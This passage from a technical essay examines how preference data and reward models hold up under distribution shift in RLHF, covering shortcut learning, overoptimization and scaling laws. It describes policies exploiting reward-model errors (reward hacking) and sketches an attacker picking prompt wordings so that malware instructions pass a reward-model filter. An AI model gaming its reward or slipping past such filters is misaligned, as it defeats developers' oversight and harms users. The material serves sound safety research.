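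Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators were also more lenient. The more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. But someone who gives nearly every prompt 100 is bound to be consistent, so filtering out inconsistent annotators may have removed some people who were drawing finer distinctions. The filtering flipped the majority verdict on nearly a fifth of prompts. They leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

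The reply is most convincing when one answer is clearly better than the other, and Ghafouri and colleagues also expect stable preferences in that case. It is less convincing for contested questions of value. A company that redesigns its labeling page can test whether the new layout changes judgments on those questions by having the same annotators repeat some old comparisons in both layouts.

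## If only the responses change, do the judgments carry over?

When a company upgrades its chatbot, the same people may ask the same questions and judge by the same standards, but the answers change. On the preference graph, the selection node S_Y points at the responses, y and y', to mark this change.

### The same two texts, whoever wrote them

The vote on a given pair of responses doesn't depend on S_Y. On direct paths such as S_Y → y → l, the response is the middle of a chain, so holding it fixed blocks them. Holding it fixed also opens the path S_Y → y ← x → l, where the response is a collider. But we hold the prompt fixed too, which blocks that path again. Therefore

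P*(l | x, y, y') = P(l | x, y, y').

If 70% of annotators chose the first of two explanations of compound interest when the old chatbot wrote them, 70% would still have chosen it if the new chatbot had written the same two.

This result holds under weaker conditions than the one for prompts. When users judge answers to their own questions, the graph contains the path S_Y → y ← x ← a → l. The prompt is the middle of a chain, so holding it fixed blocks the path. Under S_X, the prompt was a collider, so holding it fixed opened the path. If a company changes its model, the people who ask a given question will therefore still vote as before on a given pair of answers, even if the company hasn't randomized prompts or recorded anyone's traits.

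Corollary 2 of Pearl and Bareinboim lets an analyst ignore a selection node on the treatment. The responses are part of the treatment, so by this test too, the causal quantity P(l | do(x, y, y')) carries over unchanged when only the responses change.

The graph assumes that annotators judge only the texts in front of them. If the screen shows which company's model wrote each answer, brand loyalty could change the vote on identical texts. Repetition could also change it, since an annotator who finds one bulleted answer clear may find the format tiresome after reading fifty in a day. In both cases the change of policy also changes how people label, so S_L belongs on the graph alongside S_Y.

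### Replacing one policy with another

A new policy produces different responses to different prompts, and often to the same prompt on different occasions, whereas the do-operator would set the responses to a constant. Changing the policy is therefore a soft intervention, which replaces the function that determines a variable with a new rule or probability distribution that may depend on other variables. *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) provides rules for such interventions.

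One example is a regulation that would cut smoking among people under 21 by 90%. To predict its effect on lung cancer, an analyst takes the cancer rates of smokers and nonsmokers at each age and recorded level of social risk, then averages them, weighted by the smoking rates the regulation would produce. The analyst doesn't need an experiment if age and recorded social risk account for everything that affects both smoking and cancer.

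For a chatbot, the same calculation gives the share of comparisons that a new policy would win against the old one:

P*(new wins) = Σ P(x) × P_new(y | x) × P_old(y' | x) × P(y preferred to y' | x),

where the sum runs over all prompts and pairs of responses. Suppose the old policy gives a brief answer to some question 90% of the time and a detailed one 10% of the time, while the new policy does the reverse. If 70% of annotators prefer the detailed answer and two answers of the same kind split the vote evenly, the new policy wins

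0.81 × 70% + 0.18 × 50% + 0.01 × 30% = 66%

of comparisons. The company needs no new votes to work this out. It also knows the policies' probabilities, because a language model computes the probability of every word piece it writes. A regulator can only guess how far people will comply with a smoking rule.

Correa and Bareinboim give a rule for when a change of policy leaves the outcome unaffected, given the treatment. It applies if the variables held fixed separate the treatment from the outcome once we delete the arrows out of the treatment. Here the responses are the treatment and the label is the outcome. With the arrows from the responses to the label deleted, the only paths between them run through the prompt, which we hold fixed, so the rule applies.

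The check has to succeed under both policies, because a new policy may depend on variables that the old one ignored. Correa and Bareinboim report that missing this point led to a wrong conclusion in a classic example from 1995. Adding a memory of past conversations to a chatbot could create the same problem. Suppose experts and lay readers ask a question equally often, and 80% of experts but 30% of lay readers prefer the more technical of two answers. A chatbot without memory shows this pair to both groups equally often, and the technical answer gets 55% of the votes. If the new version recognizes experts and shows them the pair nine times as often as lay readers, the technical answer gets 75%. The vote on the pair changed even though only the policy did, because the annotator's traits now affect the responses.

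PRISM has a version of this problem. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) explains that up to four models answer a participant's opening prompt, and the one the participant rates highest writes all the later responses. Participants' tastes therefore affect which responses they judge. Treating the conversation so far as part of the prompt accounts for much of this effect, because the conversation includes the winning answer. An analyst who kept only the latest message would lose that correction.

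*General Transportability of Soft Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) extends the theory to several settings and proves that the effect of a soft intervention is transportable exactly when a matching effect of fixed treatments is. For a chatbot, it is enough to know how people would vote on each fixed pair and how often each prompt arrives. The paper's algorithm for finding a formula is complete, like the ones for experiments and predictions.

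In the opening example, a hospital is planning a new protocol. Patients get one treatment, may then develop a second condition, and may get another treatment that depends on it. Two other hospitals have run trials, but one differs from the target hospital in patients' survival and the other in how the second condition arises, so neither trial is enough alone. The formula combines survival rates from the hospital where survival works the same way as in the target, rates of the second condition from the other hospital, and treatment probabilities from the planned protocol.

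A long conversation has a similar structure, with a first response, the user's follow-up, a second response and a verdict. A new policy's responses change what users write next, so the later prompts shift too. The old data can still determine how well the new policy would do, as long as users react to a given answer as before and both policies respond only to the conversation so far.

### How much old data a new policy leaves

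These results assume that the source contains the pairs in question. Pearl and Bareinboim say that their method doesn't address the variability of finite samples, and this problem is severe for responses.

Formally, language models satisfy overlap. To choose the next word piece, a model computes a number for every candidate and converts these numbers to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each number and rescales the results to sum to 1. Since e to any power is positive, every text has some probability. (Many chatbots sample only from the most probable pieces, and then some texts have no chance at all.)

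But a response can have positive probability under the old policy and still be too rare to appear in the comparison data. Suppose the new policy writes only one kind of response, which the old policy wrote once in 22,000 times, and the relative frequencies of responses within that kind stay the same. Each of these responses is then 22,000 times as probable as before, and since the natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, the new policy is about 10 nats from the old one. Both responses in a relevant comparison have to be of this kind, and the old policy produced such a pair about once in 485 million. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons therefore has about one chance in 5,000 of containing one.

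Other shifts of the same size are at least as costly. Let w(y) be the density ratio, P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x), and let W = w(y) × w(y') be the ratio for a pair of independent responses. To estimate how the new policy's responses would do against each other, an analyst can weight each old comparison by W, which is called importance weighting. Uneven weights waste data, because a few heavy comparisons dominate the average. The effective sample size measures the waste by asking how many equally weighted comparisons would give about the same precision:

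n_eff = n × (average of W)² / (average of W²),

where n is the number of old comparisons and both averages are over the old policy's pairs. An upper limit follows in four steps.

1. The average of W under the old policy is 1, because multiplying each pair's old probability by W gives its new probability, and the new probabilities sum to 1.
2. For the same reason, the average of W² under the old policy equals the average of W under the new one. One factor of W converts the old probabilities into the new ones, and the other remains.
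3. Jensen's inequality says that the average of e^t is at least e raised to the average of t. With t = log W, the average of W under the new policy is at least e raised to the average of log W, which is the KL divergence for pairs.
4. Since log W = log w(y) + log w(y'), and each term averages 10 nats, the divergence for pairs is 20 nats.

Therefore n_eff ≤ n × e^(−20), so after reweighting, 100,000 old comparisons are equivalent to at most 0.0002 new ones. The company would need at least 485 million old comparisons to match one new one.

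| Distance per response | Distance per pair | Most that 100,000 comparisons can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 2 nats | 13,534 |
| 2 nats | 4 nats | 1,832 |
| 3 nats | 6 nats | 248 |
| 5 nats | 10 nats | 4.5 |
| 10 nats | 20 nats | 0.0002 |

The limit is exact when all the new policy's pairs have the same density ratio, as in the example of the rare kind of response. When the ratios vary, the true figure is lower. For example, if log W were normally distributed under the new policy, the exponent would be −40 rather than −20.

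Ten nats is also a small change when spread over a whole response. In a response of 400 word pieces, it comes to 0.025 nats per piece, so on average the new policy makes each piece it writes about 2.5% more probable than the old policy did. A reader might barely notice the difference in any one sentence.

This calculation treats every text as unrelated to every other, so it describes what reweighting can achieve. A reward model can do better by learning from responses that share features. Suppose the new policy opens every answer with a greeting that the old one used once in 22,000 answers, and otherwise writes as before. The new policy is 10 nats from the old one, but if readers don't care about greetings, the old comparisons are just as useful. Their usefulness depends on how far apart the policies are in the features that drive judgments. That distance is never larger than the distance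 between the policies' distributions over whole texts, and it may be far smaller.

### When features stop going together

Even when each feature of a new policy's responses stays within its familiar range, the features can combine in unfamiliar ways. Suppose the old chatbot cited sources mainly when it had found reliable ones, so the answers with citations were usually the accurate ones. The new chatbot adds citations to every answer. Annotators who check the facts will judge any given pair of answers as they did before, but a reward model that learned to score citations instead of accuracy will now overrate many wrong answers.

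Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much harm a change like this does, using UltraFeedback responses scored from 0 to 5 on both truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. In each comparison, they marked the response with the higher reward as preferred and broke ties at random.

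They then built four training sets of 15,000 comparisons each. The correlation between the two responses' difference in truthfulness and their difference in instruction-following was 0 in the first set and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in the others. The reward models received only the winner of each comparison and a fixed Llama 3 representation of the texts. One test used new comparisons with the same correlation as in training. The other used only comparisons in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, which made the correlation −0.8.

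| Correlation in training | Conflicting pairs expected in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, conflicting pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The second column comes from a formula that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar derive for normally distributed scores, 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. If one response is better on both features, it wins whatever weights a model gives them, so a model can learn the weights only from pairs where the features conflict. Suppose A scores 5 for truthfulness and 2 for following instructions, while B scores 2 and 4. The true rewards are 2.75 for A and 3.5 for B, so B wins. A model that weighted the features equally would choose A, but it would make no mistakes on pairs where the features agree.

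Conflicting pairs seem to be harder even with no correlation in training, since accuracy on them was still 4.8 points lower. When the two features favor different responses, the difference in reward is often small, and a slight misreading of either text can reverse the result. The training correlation accounts for the further fall from 64.5% to 57.8%. Accuracy on the familiar kind of comparison dropped by less than two points over the same range, so an ordinary held-out test would have shown little of this fall. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so a reward model trained on it would have accuracy close to that in the third row.

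Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this a statistical failure, not a failure of identification. Some training pairs conflict even at a correlation of 0.9, and with unlimited data those pairs would determine the weights. The paper's formula implies that about 2,150 of 15,000 pairs conflict.

That reading fits the results, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar didn't vary the amount of data, so we can't tell how much more data would close the gap. The test is also harsher than most changes of policy would be, since a new chatbot is unlikely to produce only conflicting pairs. Because they created the shift by selecting comparisons, the mix of prompts may have changed along with the responses.

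### Shortcuts in real preference data

Reward models trained on real preferences also rely on features that merely accompany quality. *DynaCF* (2026) calls this shortcut learning, which means relying on correlations that predict the training labels but don't match the intended task. Typical shortcuts are length, formatting, confident wording and stock phrases.

An experimenter can test for shortcuts directly by changing one feature of a response and leaving the rest alone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports such a test, which might, for example, pad a concise answer with redundant phrases. The preference models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. These figures alone don't prove an error, because people may like structure too. Comparing the models' choices with people's on the same pairs is more informative, and for vague wording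 and jargon the two differed more than 50% of the time.

A reward model can also use the author of a response as a shortcut. Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on different subsets of PRISM's users, leaving each user's data out of the training of five models, so that they could compare how well the models predicted choices with and without having trained on them. They then estimated how much the models' performance depended on each of 84 features of the responses, such as length, politeness and emotional tone, and on the information already recorded in the datasets.

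In PRISM, the strongest factor was which of the 21 language models had written each response. The reward models consistently gave higher scores to responses from some of these language models, broadly the ones that people liked better. When someone rejected a response from a generally preferred model, the reward models often got the comparison wrong if it wasn't in their training data. They did much better if it was, which suggests that they had memorized the exceptions.

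The reward models also favored longer and more complex responses on unseen comparisons, and they had to memorize cases in which people chose the simpler one. In some of the cases they memorized most, the winning response was a single word.

The result about authorship has at least two explanations. Verhoeven and colleagues believe that the reward models recognize each language model's style and use it to predict the winner, but they stress that their estimates are associations, not causal effects. A good language model's responses may also be better in ways that the 84 features don't capture, in which case the estimated effect of authorship would include real differences in quality. Their reward models had only one billion parameters, although a version with three billion gave similar results.

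The reward models should score a new policy's responses accurately if they learned real quality, but if they learned styles, a new policy could score well just by sounding like a model that people previously liked.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) raises the same concern about widely used model families. It uses ten language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families to measure how closely responses to real users' prompts match each model's style, then relates this to reward models' scores. Responses from these families are common in public preference data, so reward models trained on such data may reward a familiar style rather than quality.

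Developers can look for this bias by checking whether a reward model ranks chatbots as people do. *CHARM* (2025) uses reward models to score several chatbots' answers to one set of prompts, then compares each chatbot's win rates with those implied by Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous answers. A chatbot that wins far more often with the reward model than with people probably has a style the reward model overrates. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of win rates come from different prompts, and chatbots' rankings depend on the prompts.

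Shortcuts can also appear in the benchmarks meant to detect bad reward models. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for features that predict the label in RewardBench 2, a widely used test. Among the safety questions, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly wherever they appeared. Markdown headers helped predict it among the factual questions, as did a teacherly opening among the mathematical ones. The search covered only the benchmark's data, so it doesn't show that any reward model uses these shortcuts. A model that did use them could score well on the benchmark but misjudge responses from a policy that writes headers everywhere.

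### Prompts can leave the data too

Both problems can also arise with prompts. Prompts can fall outside the source data, and they don't have even the guarantee of formal overlap that a softmax function gives responses. Verhoeven and colleagues note that RewardBench 2 found markedly lower accuracy after removing prompts that resembled those in common training sets.

New prompts can also change how features of responses correlate, even if the policy stays the same. The same chatbot's longer answers may usually be more complete when people ask for travel advice, but more confused when they ask for simple sums. A reward model that learned to favor length from the travel prompts will do badly on the sums.

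A dataset covers rare prompts and rare responses differently, because each comparison contains one prompt but two responses. If one in a thousand of the source's prompts was about tax, 100,000 comparisons include about 100 on tax. If the old policy wrote a certain kind of response one time in a thousand, only one comparison in a million is between two such responses, so the same dataset probably includes none. It does include about 200 comparisons between a response of that kind and an ordinary one. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, those are enough to put the rare responses on the same scale as the rest, which removes most of the disadvantage of having no direct comparisons between them.

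A more important difference is that training moves a policy toward whatever responses the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates, whereas people don't start asking tax questions because a reward model overrates the answers.

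## What changes when the policy chooses responses by their learned reward?

When a company upgrades its chatbot for reasons of its own, the new responses have nothing to do with the reward model's mistakes. If it trains the chatbot on the reward model's scores instead, the responses change because of those scores, mistakes included. On the preference graph, this puts a chain of arrows behind the selection node S_Y:

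annotators' labels → fitted reward model → new policy → new responses.

People still judge any given pair of texts as they did before. But the responses now depend on accidents in the training labels, such as a misclick or a pair that happened to go to an unusual annotator, and the reward model's errors depend on the same accidents. The fitted model is therefore a common cause of which responses appear and how wrong their scores are.

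Suppose a company tests 100 ways to open an answer by comparing each one with a standard opening 25 times. If they are all exactly as good as the standard, the average opening wins half its comparisons, but the luckiest wins about 75%. If a new policy uses one of these openings for unrelated reasons, the opening's estimated win rate is as likely to be too low as too high. But if the policy chooses the opening with the best record, the estimate is about 25 points too high.

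### How much of a high score is quality?

If a response's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both have standard normal distributions, then scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-100 sampling picks a response with an average score of about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to that score because they have the same variance, so the selected response has an average quality of only about 1.77. Choosing by quality directly would raise that average to 2.51.

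Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If quality and error are independent and normal with mean zero, then

average quality at score s = s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

| Responses sampled | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Limit on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.40 nats |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.62 nats |
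| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 5.91 nats |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 8.21 nats |

The last column is log N − (N − 1)/N, an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from the original policy. Many papers treated this formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only a bound. If a policy has two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples we draw. For long texts that are each very improbable, the formula is nearly exact until N is large enough for samples to repeat. Best-of-100 sampling is already a large shift by the standards of the last section. After reweighting, 100,000 comparisons from the original policy would be worth about 40 comparisons between best-of-100 winners.

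In this idealized case, the chosen response's score is on average twice its true reward, but choosing by score never does harm, and sampling more responses always helps. Gao and colleagues call this overestimation regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a policy gets worse as its score rises, the errors must differ from the ones assumed here.

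### Errors with heavy tails

Selecting responses by their learned reward can fail if very large errors are too common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when quality and error are independent, the tails of the error can determine whether selection works. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of responses scoring above a threshold rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the error has a heavy tail and quality a much lighter one, average quality eventually falls back to its level without selection.

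The table shows the average quality of responses at each score. Quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the heavy-tailed errors follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution.

| Score | Quality if errors are normal | Quality if errors are heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
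| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

If the reward model's errors are normally distributed, a response that scores 10 is probably both unusually good and scored with an unusually large error, because two moderate deviations are more likely than one enormous one. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a single enormous error is more likely, and the response itself is probably ordinary.

A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. Suppose that errors larger than t occur with probability 1/t³ under the old policy. A new policy could produce responses with errors above 1,000 once in a thousand times, where the old policy did so once in a billion. This would raise the average score by about 1.5 with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. If the new policy instead produced errors above a million once in a million times, the gain would be the same and the divergence would be about 0.00003 nats. Kwa and colleagues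 prove that whenever the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy gets as high an average score as you like while staying as close as you like to the old policy. Such a policy is hardly any better than the old one, since nearly all its responses are the same as before. Training may not find such a policy, and they think a less extreme outcome is more likely under an ordinary KL penalty.

Their measurements suggest that reward models don't usually have this problem. Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. They also searched for strings of text with extreme scores. A policy that used the best string from this search in 1% of its responses would move more than 13 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. These results cover only two fairly small models, and the tails of the errors can only be inferred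 from the scores. The search also covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

Even light-tailed errors can keep selection from finding the best responses if the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a reward model that is right on average at every level of quality. It scores very good and very bad responses perfectly, but its errors on middling ones, with quality between −1 and 1, have a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling responses with large positive errors. As selection gets stronger, the quality of the selected responses settles at no more than 1, although much better responses exist.

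### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average accuracy on responses from the original policy, but this can guarantee little. In an invented example, one in 10,000 of a policy's responses is nonsense containing the phrase "verified by experts", with a true reward of −2. Half of the rest have a true reward of 1 and half have 0. The reward model gives the nonsense a 5 and scores everything else perfectly. Its mean squared error is 7²/10,000 = 0.0049, and only about one test comparison in 5,000 contains any nonsense.

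Now train a policy on these scores with an ideal optimizer and one of three KL penalties.

| KL penalty β | Share of nonsense | Average score | Average true reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 nats |
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.14 nats |
| 0.5 | 34% | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.7 nats |
| 0.25 | 99.9% | 5.00 | −2.00 | 9.2 nats |

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three responses. The reward agrees with quality on the two common responses, but optimization shifts the policy toward the third, which is the worst and appeared 2% of the time before optimization.

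We can bound the damage. Let w be the density ratio of a response and e the error in its score. The average error under the new policy is the average of w × e under the old one, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

average of w × e ≤ √( average of w² × average of e² ).

The average of w² under the old policy equals the average of w under the new one, as in the last section's calculation for pairs. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) calls this average the coverage coefficient, C. If ε² is the mean squared error on the old policy's responses, the average error on the new policy's responses is at most √(C × ε²). A policy that writes only nonsense has C = 10,000, which gives √(10,000 × 0.0049) = 7. The error on the nonsense is exactly 7, so the bound can't be improved in this example.

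Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this if its only information about quality comes from sampling the old policy and looking up that policy's probabilities and the reward model's scores. For any such algorithm and any C from 16 up to the largest value the old policy allows, there is a case in which some policy with coverage of at most C beats the algorithm by at least ¼√(C × ε²). The algorithm cannot tell whether a rare response with a high score is excellent or overrated. For a policy that always gives the top-scoring response, *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) bounds the loss by the largest error among the candidates, so a single large error can matter more than thousands of accurate scores.

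Huang and colleagues derive a bound on the loss from best-of-N sampling that has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to C/N, because more samples are likelier to include a good response. The other grows as √(N × ε²), because more samples are also likelier to include rare responses that the reward model may overrate. Even with the best choice of N, the bound shrinks only as ε^(2/3), so making the typical error ε 1,000 times smaller would tighten it by a factor of about 100. They also construct cases in which best-of-N sampling does this badly.

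A KL penalty partly fixes this problem. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026), if rewards are bounded and β is fixed, the loss from training on a flawed reward is at most a constant times the root-mean-square error on the old policy's responses. So for a given penalty, a small enough average error guarantees a good policy. But in the worst case the constant is e^(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest score. In the nonsense example R is 5, so the constant is about 22,000 at β = 1 and nearly 10¹⁸ at β = 0.25, and the average error can't be made small enough for the guarantee to be useful.

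The exponential comes from the form of the penalty. Huang and colleagues study an alternative based on the χ² divergence, which penalizes the average density ratio rather than the average of its logarithm. Under the optimal policy, a response's density ratio then grows linearly with its score instead of exponentially. In the nonsense example, a KL penalty achieves an average true reward of at most 0.72, whatever its coefficient, while a χ² penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 achieves 0.99, with nonsense in only 0.4% of responses. With the right coefficient, the method's loss is within a constant factor of the best that any algorithm can guarantee. But the right coefficient depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know. Lowering the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.001 in the example would raise the share of nonsense to 40%.

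### What happens in experiments

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first careful measurements in 2022. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human labelers. The gold model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

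The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed

d × (α − β_d × d) for best-of-N sampling, and

d × (α − β_d × log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β_d are constants fitted to each proxy (β_d has no connection with the KL penalty). The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β_d). They chose its form using data up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction up to N = 60,000.

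Larger proxies and more data made the gold score peak higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, so in this experiment a more capable policy was no quicker to exploit the proxy's mistakes. A KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier, without improving the gold score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

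Independent normal errors can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the proxy's failures outside its training distribution. For instance, longer answers may be better in the training data up to a length that few of them reach, and the policy then exceeds it. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the responses with the largest errors also tend to have features that people dislike, which would make error and quality dependent. Both explanations can hold at once, as when a policy pads its answers.

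A year later, Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much reward models can differ when fitted to the same preference data. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then fitted each copy to the same comparisons five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The reward models were almost equally accurate on new comparisons from the same source. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

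But two models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses, out of the same 16, more than half the time. Each model also scored its top choices well above the scores they got from models from other runs. Since the 25 models learned from the same judgments, differences between them can only be error. The disagreement grew during reinforcement learning, especially under a weak KL penalty, because the policy was moving toward responses that one particular model overrated.

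Averaging several reward models removes the errors that differ between them but leaves the errors they share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its average reward approaches the policy that would be trained on the average of all such models, which still contains their shared biases. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles of five models helped, but summarizers trained for factual accuracy still wrote too little, and those trained for general quality still wrote too much.

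The same pattern appears with newer models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model as the gold standard and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N sampling reached on new prompts, with N up to 8,192.

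The peak grew very slowly with data. A straight line in √(log M) explained 99% of its variation for the smallest proxy, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. Aouad and colleagues derive this form from a simple model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. If the policy may move at most K nats, and a fraction p of responses suit any given prompt, then

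gain in quality ≤ σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ).

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If a fraction p of responses suit the prompt, about 2pM of these do. Data about them can at most be used to identify the best one, and the best of n normal draws grows only as √(2 log n). At p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by 37%. The formula also indicates that each doubling of the data adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the total distance a policy can usefully move. Moving beyond that total risks exploiting errors in the learned reward.

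The derivation ignores everything a reward model can learn from features that responses share, so its close fit to real text is surprising. For the smallest proxy, log M fit nearly as well, at 99.0% against 99.2%, so the experiment is stronger evidence against fast growth than for this exact curve. Like the 2022 study, the experiment used a model in place of people, and it selected among existing responses without training a policy.

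The problem also occurs in methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied such methods, including direct preference optimization, and found that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted them too, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

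Distance alone is a poor measure of how much selection has taken place. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-N sampling does for the same gain in score, because a policy can change in ways that don't affect its reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recently found that best-of-N sampling comes close to the highest reward possible at each distance, while three common training methods fall well short of it.

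### When somebody chooses the prompts

Prompts can also be selected by the scores of the responses they produce. Suppose a company blocks any answer that its reward model scores below some threshold, and an attacker wants instructions for writing malware. The attacker tries 100 wordings and keeps the one whose answer scores highest. All the answers are equally harmful, so the differences between their scores come entirely from the reward model's errors. If those errors are standard normal, the error in the highest score averages 2.51, compared with 1.77 in best-of-100 sampling, where the selection also favored quality.

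Even without an attacker, a developer who does rejection sampling by keeping the highest-scoring responses across all prompts can favor some prompts merely because the free constant in their scores is high. An optimizer can also change the prompt directly. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) describes experiments that use an optimizer to revise a language model's prompt to increase a proxy reward, and then measure how often the model's responses raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

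In a conversation, the policy's first reply affects what the user writes next, and both become part of the next prompt. So if the reward model shaped the first reply, the reward model's errors also influence the second prompt. Casper and colleagues point out that a question-answering model trained with RLHF would have an incentive to steer people away from difficult topics.

The free constant makes this incentive worse. In the earlier example, the tax answer scored 1.5 and the perhaps equally good recipe scored 3. This gap does no harm when developers train a policy on single exchanges. But if they train it on its total score over a whole conversation, a first reply that turns the user's attention from tax to dinner earns an extra 1.5 points. Comparing two answers to the same prompt could not reveal that this bonus is spurious.

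Responses, for their part, can change without any selection on error. When a company uses its reward model to evaluate a competitor's chatbot, the responses are new, but nobody chose them for their scores. The reward model may still be inaccurate on unfamiliar text, as it would be on unfamiliar prompts, but there is no particular reason for its errors to be flattering. (If the competitor trained on the same public preference data, there may be.)

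The main difference between distribution shifts is whether the training labels influence which prompts or responses are chosen. They do if the new prompts or responses would have been different had the annotators' random choices come out differently, and we should then expect the scores to be too high. This applies to an attacker's prompts and the trained policy's responses, but not to ordinary new questions or a competitor's responses.

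It still matters whether the prompts or the responses shift. People mostly ask questions because they want answers, and an attacker can try only a limited number of wordings, whereas training adjusts every response the policy gives. An error that adds the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt affects thresholds and conversations, but it never changes how two answers to that prompt rank. Much of the error that comes with new prompts is therefore harmless in single exchanges. But when users judge answers to their own questions, a change in prompts can invalidate the old judgments even if nobody chose the new prompts for their reward. Training a policy on the reward leaves those judgments valid, but the policy exploits errors in the reward estimate.

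### Is this a tractable problem?

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods could reasonably address within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which would require a method that is no longer RLHF. They call this distinction soft. They class the distribution shift that comes from training a reward model and a policy together as tractable, but reward hacking, in which the policy exploits an imperfect reward, as fundamental.

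The argument for calling the problem "tractable" is that people can judge the new policy's responses as well as they judged the old one's, so a developer can collect fresh labels on those responses and refit the reward model. Casper and colleagues describe this as the usual solution. It works particularly well on errors that the policy has exploited, because exploiting an error makes it common. In the nonsense example, the original policy produced so little nonsense that 1,000 comparisons would probably contain none. After training at β = 0.5, more than half of all comparisons would contain some, and annotators would reject it at once.

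Underrated responses are harder to correct than overrated ones. If the reward model underrates a response by 3 points, training at β = 0.5 makes that response about 400 times rarer, relative to others, than accurate scores would have made it. New labels will then seldom cover it. Casper and colleagues warn that overrated features spread through the feedback data while underrated ones disappear, and that mistakes become difficult to correct once the policy stops producing alternatives. A developer can limit this by keeping some responses from the original policy in each new batch, but some labels will then go to text the policy no longer produces.

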